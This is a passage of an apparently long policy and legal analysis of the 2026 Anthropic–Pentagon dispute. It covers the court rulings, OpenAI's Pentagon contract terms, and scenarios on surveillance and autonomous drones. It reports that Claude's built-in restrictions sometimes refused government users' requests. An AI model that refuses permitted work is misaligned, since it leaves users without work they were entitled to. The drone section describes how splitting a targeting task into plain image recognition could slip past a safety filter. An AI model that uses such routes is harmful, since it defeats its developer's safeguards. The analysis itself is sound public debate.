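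None of these reported uses broke either limit. The surveillance limit protects Americans, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans made the final decisions. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

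The war shows how little the weapons limit covers. It prohibits weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", so it permits any system in which a person approves each strike, however briefly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, and each may have had far longer to consider a target, but Anthropic's limit set no minimum time for review. It therefore doesn't address the fear that tired officers will approve whatever the software suggests.

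### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. The California court suspended the government's orders in March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In June, with at least two-thirds of its AI work moved off Anthropic's products, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune. The 180 days ended on 1 September with the work unfinished. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports.

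Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had a strong incentive to say so, and he offered no test results. But he also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake even without a dispute, because the best model changes so often. Anthropic would therefore probably have lost its special position on classified networks even if it had accepted every term.

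### What Anthropic lost and what leverage it kept

In court, Anthropic described losses far beyond its Pentagon contract. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it. The company feared that, if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue.

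These were forecasts, and the California court's order in March kept the harshest measures from taking full effect. The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement, according to the case record. Anthropic's later growth supports that description, since at its third-quarter rate the company earns $2 billion in about 11 days.

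In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban and the designation, Mint reports. The passages Mint quotes give no figure for losses so far. Anthropic also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan. By the time the prospectus became public in October, the courts had reached opposite conclusions on the two designations. In November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case Anthropic lost, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

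Anthropic also cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a decision that drew much less attention. Amodei says this cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. If he is right, that is more than the Pentagon contract could have paid. But the US government welcomed the decision, so Anthropic did not risk retaliation for it.

Anthropic's best leverage came from a new model, Mythos. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix security flaws. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about working together on it. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was apparently adopting Mythos there while removing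 Anthropic's older models elsewhere.

The government's interest in Mythos undermines its claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with, but it did not get Anthropic its old contract back. Officials could use Mythos to protect computer networks without settling whether a supplier may set limits on weapons and surveillance. A better model may get a company back into talks with the government, but the Pentagon has shown no sign of accepting the two limits in return.

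### Did refusing achieve anything?

Anthropic kept both limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. As far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, nobody used Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The refusal may have succeeded in keeping Claude out of such work, but whether frontier models in general stay out of it now depends on the terms that other companies accepted and on the law.

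Anthropic's refusal influenced a competitor. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI renegotiated some of the terms of its deal. Without Anthropic's public stand, far fewer people would have known what to object to in that deal, and OpenAI might not have renegotiated.

The punishment may have done more to discourage other companies from keeping their commitments. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that no company could keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Although the officials had taken Anthropic's side, their reasoning is sound, since a smaller company could not assume it would survive the same treatment. But executives at other companies have also seen Anthropic defy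 the Pentagon and continue to grow.

In February, *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the dispute as a defining test of whether responsible AI deployment is "genuinely possible". The case shows that a developer can keep a specific, public limit under severe government pressure. It is weak evidence about how developers usually behave, because Anthropic was unusually able to afford a refusal. Government contracts supplied less than 1% of its revenue, while its coding assistant was bringing in billions of dollars a year, according to journalist Barbara Booth. Anthropic had also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, which would have made a retreat hard to explain to its staff.

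One case also cannot separate the effect of the limits from that of Anthropic's quarrel with the government. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the California court found that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. A company that kept the same limits quietly, or had better relations with the White House, might have lost only the contract, or nothing.

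The limits may also never have prevented anything. The Pentagon denied wanting Claude for either purpose, and no public evidence contradicts it. Anthropic's firmness here is also little evidence that it will keep its promises about developing its own models, since it has already revised those. By Amodei's own reasoning, even the weapons limit will be tested only when Anthropic has a model it considers reliable enough.

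## May a government exclude a supplier because of its limits?

Two American courts have ruled on the government's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August 2026, a judge in California found that most of the measures were illegal punishment. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the measure that keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

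### Not buying, excluding and boycotting

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else. Nobody disputes this, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch. A harsher step is to exclude the supplier's products from defence work, so that other contractors cannot use them there either. A secondary boycott, which forbids contractors to deal with the supplier at all, is harsher still. Hegseth ordered one on 27 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March that, under this order, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

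Trump's order of the same day was separate, and it also bound agencies that had nothing to do with defence.

| Measure | Legal basis | When it applied | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Pentagon work to other suppliers | Ordinary purchasing powers | During 2026 | Nobody challenged it |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | No statute named | From 27 February until the March injunction | California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
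| Hegseth's secondary boycott | None, as the government conceded | From 27 February until the March injunction | California court struck it down |
| Exclusion from national security systems | Section 3252 | From 4 March until the March injunction | California court struck it down |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work | Section 4713 | Since 4 March | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

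The boycott had some effect even though Hegseth had no power to order it. Several law firms warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's lawyers later argued that Hegseth could not have meant to do something he had no authority to do. But he never withdrew the order, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

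### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic's products under two laws. One, section 3252 of title 10, dates from the defence act for 2011, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry was exposing military networks to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. He may do so only to address the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. He must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which such measures he considered.

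Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it. Its definition is broader, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The supplier should normally get notice and a chance to respond before being excluded, but the head of an agency can postpone both if national security urgently requires it. Hegseth postponed both. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on 4 March and the determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

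Anthropic filed two separate cases on 9 March, and the one in the D.C. Circuit was not an appeal from the one in California. It filed two because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a trial court, together with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

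### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic won on all but one of its claims, though not against every agency it sued.

The most important claim was that the government had punished Anthropic for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Lin had to decide whether the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures and, if so, whether the government would have taken them anyway. Her best evidence was officials' own writing. Hegseth accused Anthropic in his announcement of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

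The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under similar limits for two years without calling them a security risk. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin reasoned that if this was the real worry, accepting the contract would not have spared Anthropic from punishment.

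She also pointed out that the orders came on 27 February, the day after Amodei's public refusal. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Hegseth had set that date as the deadline before Amodei made his statement. The timing fits punishment for refusing the contract as well as for speaking about it.

Lin then had to distinguish between declining to buy from a company and punishing it. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it governs. When it ends a contract over something the contractor said, they weigh its interest in getting the work done against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a customer's powers do not include telling third parties to shun a company or making a public example of it. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too, since the measures were far broader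 than any security risk the government had described could justify. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no when she asked whether it could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

Anthropic's second successful claim was that the government had denied it due process, the fair procedure guaranteed by the Fifth Amendment. A company has a right to be considered for federal work, and Lin held that Anthropic should have heard the accusations and had a chance to answer them before losing that right. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A hearing might well have made a difference, because Michael's memo rested on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, which the company could easily have corrected.

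Lin found that Congress meant section 3252 to address covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms, and that asking awkward questions does not make a company an adversary. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. In his six identical letters to congressional committees, he did not discuss any less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

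Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a proper reason. Hegseth ordered it on a Friday, and Michael produced the supporting memo the following Monday. Michael's reasons then changed. On 17 March he swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he described only the risk from future updates. Lin saw further evidence of pretext in Michael's email of 4 March, in which he told Amodei that a deal was close.

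On a related claim, Lin ruled against nine agencies that had obeyed Trump, including the Pentagon and the Treasury, because they had cut Anthropic off without legal authority. She ruled for five others, including NASA, whose steps looked provisional.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to order every agency to drop a company, because Anthropic had cited only a few procurement laws in passing. This leaves a sizeable gap in the protection she gave, since a president who ordered the same ban after a fair procedure, and without trying to punish anyone's speech, might win.

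Lin permanently barred the government from carrying out the measures and refused to delay her order, but she still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts lawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed her March injunction, and both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

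### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three judges in Washington had indicated their views at a hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. They divided the same way in September, with Katsas and Rao, both appointed by Trump, on one side and Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, on the other.

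Katsas, who wrote for the majority, based his argument on the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product's design to manipulate how it works. Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas concluded that this was manipulation, and a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But he read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its motive, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

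This reasoning has practical appeal. If a missile defence fails because a model declined to act, the developer's good intentions don't help the officer relying on it. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The court also thought that the dispute over an overseas operation, apparently the Maduro raid, had given the Pentagon reason to wonder whether Claude would perform when needed.

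The evidence about the two limits themselves is weaker. The refusals Lin described came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from Claude Gov. She treated the two limits as purely contractual, while Katsas stressed that Anthropic could enforce them through training. The company could train them into a future model, and the Pentagon might not notice. But any other developer could do the same, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

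The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to object. It considered any missing steps harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about the section 3252 designation, holding that Hegseth's determination did not prove he would have ignored better information. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

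Henderson thought the majority had read the law far too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". MeriTalk reports that she warned a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

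The wording of section 4713 gives some support to both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in its list, which suggests that the other items need no malice. But a general phrase at the end of a list usually refers to things like those before it, and this list begins with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

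Henderson's argument seems stronger. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which every software company does to its own product, so the definition cannot distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority gave him wide discretion on both.

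### How both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different words. Anthropic can be a "person" that "manipulates" its own product under section 4713 without being an "adversary" that would "subvert" a system under section 3252. The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin considered Trump's order and the boycott, which were far broader than the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both supply chain decisions on the same day, about the same company and after the same dispute. Lin found that he was punishing the company's speech, while Katsas found that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. He may have had both motives, but Lin held that the government would not have acted as it did without the motive to punish speech. Neither court has to follow the other, so the disagreement can last until a higher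 court settles it.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may still use Claude, and contractors may use it in work for other customers. During the California case, government lawyers said the section 3252 designation would let a contractor use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That concession matters less now, because the exclusion still in force is based on the other law, and the Pentagon has told contractors not to use Anthropic's products in any work for it.

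### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists three more of Anthropic's arguments: that Hegseth bypassed the law's rules on notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The due process argument looks promising, since Lin used the D.C. Circuit's Hesai decision to reach the opposite result.

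The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the full court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, but that is a small sample, and appeals courts rehear very few cases. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

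### What would each outcome mean for other suppliers?

The courts are unlikely to require the Pentagon to buy a model with limits it dislikes, but they can still decide how much else a supplier may lose by insisting on those limits.

If the September ruling stands, a supplier that keeps a limit risks exclusion from all Pentagon work, including work as a subcontractor. The supplier could not rely on the Pentagon's earlier acceptance of the limit, since the Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's. Other agencies could use section 4713 too. A health agency might try to exclude a model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses, but the agency would have to show a risk to national security.

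The ruling also gives suppliers a reason to prefer weaker safeguards. The majority called trained refusals manipulation, though they can stop a forbidden use as it happens. A cautious supplier might so put its limits only in the contract and train none of them into the model. Even that might not protect the supplier, because the majority counted Anthropic's ability to train such limits against it, and every developer has that ability.

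Henderson's reading would protect a supplier that is open about its limits from the supply chain label, but not from losing sales. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, and it could probably write contracts that bar its contractors from using the model in defence work. Anthropic could probably survive those losses because it sells mostly to civilian customers. A drone company with hardly any civilian customers could not, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would give such a company little more freedom to set limits.

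Winning on procedure alone might change little for Anthropic. In Hesai and two earlier cases, the D.C. Circuit found procedural faults but left the designations in place while officials corrected those faults. Anthropic could likewise remain excluded while Hegseth heard its objections, and he could then reach the same decision.

A victory on free speech grounds would protect a supplier's criticism of the government more than the limit itself. Officials could still exclude a company over its limits by waiting a while, giving neutral reasons and documenting them better. A supplier that explained its limits in public might then have a stronger case than one that refused quietly, because it could more easily show that officials had reacted to what it said. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech, but her evidence of retaliation came mostly from the public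 dispute.

The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, could also overturn her ruling. That might revive Trump's ban and the section 3252 designation, but probably not the boycott, because the government no longer claims any legal basis for it. For a company with mostly civilian customers, protection from the boycott is the most valuable protection, because it could lose far more revenue from a boycott than from losing a Pentagon contract.

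The protection is slow, however, and contractors may go further than the law requires. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction, and a smaller company might not survive that wait. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stops using them even for civilian work gives the government part of what Hegseth's boycott was meant to achieve.

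## What do the other companies' contracts forbid, and could anyone detect a breach?

OpenAI's published terms for classified work forbid deliberately tracking Americans with data from commercial brokers, even though American law allows it. On autonomous weapons, they forbid only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids. OpenAI has released just a few paragraphs of its contract, and the public knows even less about what Google, xAI and the other suppliers signed.

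### What the law leaves open

These contracts start from the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic rejected. Tillipman, a specialist in government contract law, argues in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that nothing in procurement law stops a supplier from asking for narrower terms. The terms it can get depend on the type of purchase and the negotiations. A company that accepts the standard therefore chooses to do so, and how much it gives up depends on how much the law permits.

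US law permits a lot of government surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get records of someone's past movements from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think it needed a warrant for data it had bought. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that no law stops the government from having AI analyse such data in bulk, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. Agencies may also keep Americans' communications that they pick up while spying on foreigners, which they call "incidental" collection. The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026) says AI could also use tax returns and federal employment files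 to build detailed profiles.

The law on autonomous weapons is looser still. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, points out in a letter to Hegseth. The laws of war still apply, so using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would be illegal almost anywhere that civilians live. Directive 3000.09 describes how officials must review and test autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

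In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon repeated that it wanted neither thing and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Tech Policy Press infers from Hegseth's position that the government thinks mass surveillance is sometimes legal, since otherwise it would have lost nothing by accepting a ban. That doesn't quite follow, because Hegseth also objected to letting any supplier set the rules.

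The Atlantic separately reported that in the last hours of the talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, which could include their movements and card payments. The account seems to come from Anthropic's side. It and the Pentagon's denial could both be true if officials do not regard analysing lawfully purchased data as surveillance.

### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

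OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, published the main terms the next day, and announced additional language on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the addition before the two sides had formally signed it.

| Clause | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols | Nothing clear. This is a permission, and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements |
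| The system will not direct autonomous weapons by itself "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Nothing. If no rule requires human control, the clause does not apply |
| It will not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Nothing, for the same reason |
| AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09 | Little. The clause repeats Pentagon policy, though it names the version of January 2023 |
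| Intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance law and related orders | Nothing |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Probably nothing, since any legal constraint might make the monitoring "constrained" |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | Nothing. That act already restricts the use of troops as police |
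| Added 2 March: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Something, unless the opening words "Consistent with applicable laws" reduce it to what the law already says |
| Added 2 March: the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, including with commercially acquired data | A real prohibition, because the law allows this |

If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model illegally, a clause that repeats the law would make that a breach of contract too, which would give OpenAI grounds to leave. But such a clause does not forbid anything the law allows.

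The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is much narrower than the company's public red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which has no exceptions. The contract bans such use only where a rule "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires something vaguer, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander might exercise that judgment just by deciding to launch the weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no rule requires human control and that the clause forbids nothing. Either an unpublished part of the contract contains a stronger ban, or OpenAI promises more in its summary than in its contract.

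Officials have not made this clearer. According to The Atlantic, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that the contract simply permitted "all lawful use". He also said the government would honour it as written and that mass domestic surveillance had never been the aim.

The March addition is better than the first version. Legal experts told The Atlantic that the difference is meaningful and that the addition seems to go beyond existing law. A government lawyer might argue that a ban "consistent with applicable laws" is no wider than those laws, but that reading would leave the sentence about commercial data with no purpose, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. Oddly, the contract records what the Pentagon "understands" instead of stating a prohibition, although the Pentagon would find it hard to disown an interpretation it had signed.

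OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), Altman said they would need "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement. OpenAI has not published the wording of this exclusion, so it isn't clear whether it covers intelligence staff outside those agencies, such as those in a combatant command.

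### Location data from a broker

Suppose the security officer at an army base has six months of location records for phones in the area. The Pentagon bought the records from a broker, and they identify each phone by a number instead of its owner's name. The officer asks OpenAI's model which phones were at a protest outside the base and where each one was at night.

The February terms would probably allow this. The purchase was legal, and a search with a stated purpose is arguably not "unconstrained". The most serious obstacle is a reference to Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which a local protest does not provide. But that sentence applies only to intelligence activities, and the officer could call the search base security.

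On a plain reading, the March addition forbids it, because the tracking is deliberate, the data is commercial, and most of the protesters are presumably American. The officer could argue that a device number is not "personal or identifiable" information, but that defence is weak because a phone's overnight location is usually its owner's home.

A search for spies would be harder to challenge. The officer might ask which phones had visited both the base and a foreign embassy. The results would include many Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was looking for foreign agents and had found the Americans incidentally. The clause also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", which may exclude many immigrants. OpenAI did not define the clause's main terms or answer The Atlantic's question about undocumented immigrants and people without permanent residence.

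Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told the magazine that "surveillance" has a much narrower meaning in national security law than in ordinary speech. He dismissed the additions as "vaporous things that seem good". His dismissal seems too harsh as an answer to the officer's first question but about right as an answer to the second.

### A drone that takes its targets from a server

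Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield and sends pictures to a distant server. OpenAI's model identifies an enemy truck and returns its position. The drone, guided by its own software, then flies to the truck and destroys it without anyone approving the attack.

OpenAI says its agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, while such weapons would need a model running on an "edge" device, in or near the weapon itself. A drone does need one if it has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. But a drone with a working link can get its targets from a server, and a delay of several seconds hardly matters if the target is a parked truck. Cloud-only access therefore keeps OpenAI's models out of some autonomous weapons, probably including those that armies most want, but not all of them.

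The contract might not forbid this drone either. The model would be independently directing a weapon, but if the Pentagon had reviewed and approved the weapon under Directive 3000.09, its lawyers could argue that no rule required human control. The drone would clearly cross only OpenAI's broader red line.

The company would then depend on its safety stack. A filter could easily catch a request to choose someone to kill. It would have more trouble if the drone's designers asked the model only to find trucks in a picture and left the decision to attack to other software, because the request would look like ordinary image recognition.

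OpenAI's part in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest comes fairly close to such work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes that part as translating spoken commands for a team led by Applied Intuition, which is different from choosing targets. Armies can also build autonomous weapons without frontier models. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 about fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips.

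### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

A supplier that relies on existing law to restrict how its models are used could lose those restrictions if the law changes. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore follow them when using its models even if the rules are later relaxed.

The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but only in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers, without a date, to whatever law or policy "requires". The contract also refers to "applicable law", which normally means the law in force when somebody acts. It names the National Security Act of 1947 and the surveillance act of 1978, but the years are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times.

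*All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company intended the phrase to mean the law at the time of signing. A court might consider that intention if it found the text ambiguous, but it would want evidence that the Pentagon shared it. A clause in the unpublished part of the contract could settle the question, and OpenAI would have strong reason to publish it.

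Freezing the rules would help most on surveillance, where Congress or the president might loosen them. It would help less on weapons, because the 2023 directive already gives the Pentagon a way to approve autonomous weapons.

### OpenAI's July principles

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with armed forces, intelligence agencies and police, after consulting its staff and David Kris, an outside national security expert. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and are consistent with the restrictions it announced in February.

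That is hard to accept for weapons. The principles let humans approve the conditions for an attack rather than each attack, because appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the target type, area, duration and other constraints. The drone in the example could qualify if a commander had authorised it to attack enemy trucks in one valley for the next two hours. OpenAI says targeting needs "heightened scrutiny" but is "not categorically disallowed". In practice, it has narrowed a ban on directing autonomous weapons to a ban on doing so without adequate human judgment.

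The principles are also more demanding than Anthropic's weapons limit because they require OpenAI to consider whether the people reviewing an AI system's output have the time and understanding to disagree with it. Having one officer approve hundreds of suggested targets a day might satisfy Anthropic's limit but fail this test.

OpenAI opposes the "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a country's own population. That wording could allow the analysis of purchased location data if the law authorised it, even though the March addition forbids such analysis when it is deliberate. But OpenAI also opposes using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, which might cover the search for protesters.

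Principles bind only the company that publishes them, so the Pentagon has to follow these only as far as its contract requires. OpenAI plans to build a kind of "case law" by applying them to particular projects, but it promises to share those precedents only within the company. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the exceptions are growing. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still reported that OpenAI barred the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which most readers would take to mean a complete ban.

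### Google, xAI and the May agreements

xAI reached a deal for classified systems in February 2026, a few days before OpenAI, according to an Axios report that Warren cites. Google followed in April. Neither company's classified-network contract is public. The Intercept was still waiting for them in September, after suing to get them.

Google's limits, as press accounts describe them, rely partly on statements about what the parties do or do not intend. Such statements are weaker than prohibitions. If a contract says that the Pentagon "shall not" use a model for mass surveillance, any such use is a breach. If it says only that the Pentagon "does not intend" to, the Pentagon could sign honestly and change its mind a year later without breaching the contract. A court might still use the statement to interpret an unclear clause elsewhere in the contract.

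On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" and gave almost no other details. Warren asks whether all eight signed the same terms, and whether OpenAI's terms still match what it published in February. A new agreement could have replaced OpenAI's surveillance clause without anyone outside noticing.

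The May agreements may also have been meant to pressure Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would persuade the company to give up its limits. The Pentagon said publicly that it did not want to depend on a single supplier, and buying from several companies serves both purposes.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The documents that The Intercept obtained include a modification of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, numbered P00003, which contains a request for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026, according to another document that the company and the government signed that day, so it may have accepted the phrase.

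OpenAI says it had the phrase removed from a draft, and the Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract. According to The Intercept, the lawyer later said that the file was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The lawyer gave no date, and the correct version has not appeared.

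The public evidence does not show which version the two sides signed. The signature of 6 February proves that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not that this version contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon could disprove it by releasing a single page, so the company would be taking a considerable risk if it were lying. On the other hand, the lawyer's first answer was just as specific. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its articles disclose.)

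Even if OpenAI had agreed to the phrase, it would not necessarily have dropped its red lines. A bomb-disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives, and most people would welcome fewer refusals there. But "minimal" sets no lower limit on refusals, and OpenAI had said publicly that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* that the later agreement still provides for custom models for military missions, though officials have blacked out much of it.

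### Who could see a breach?

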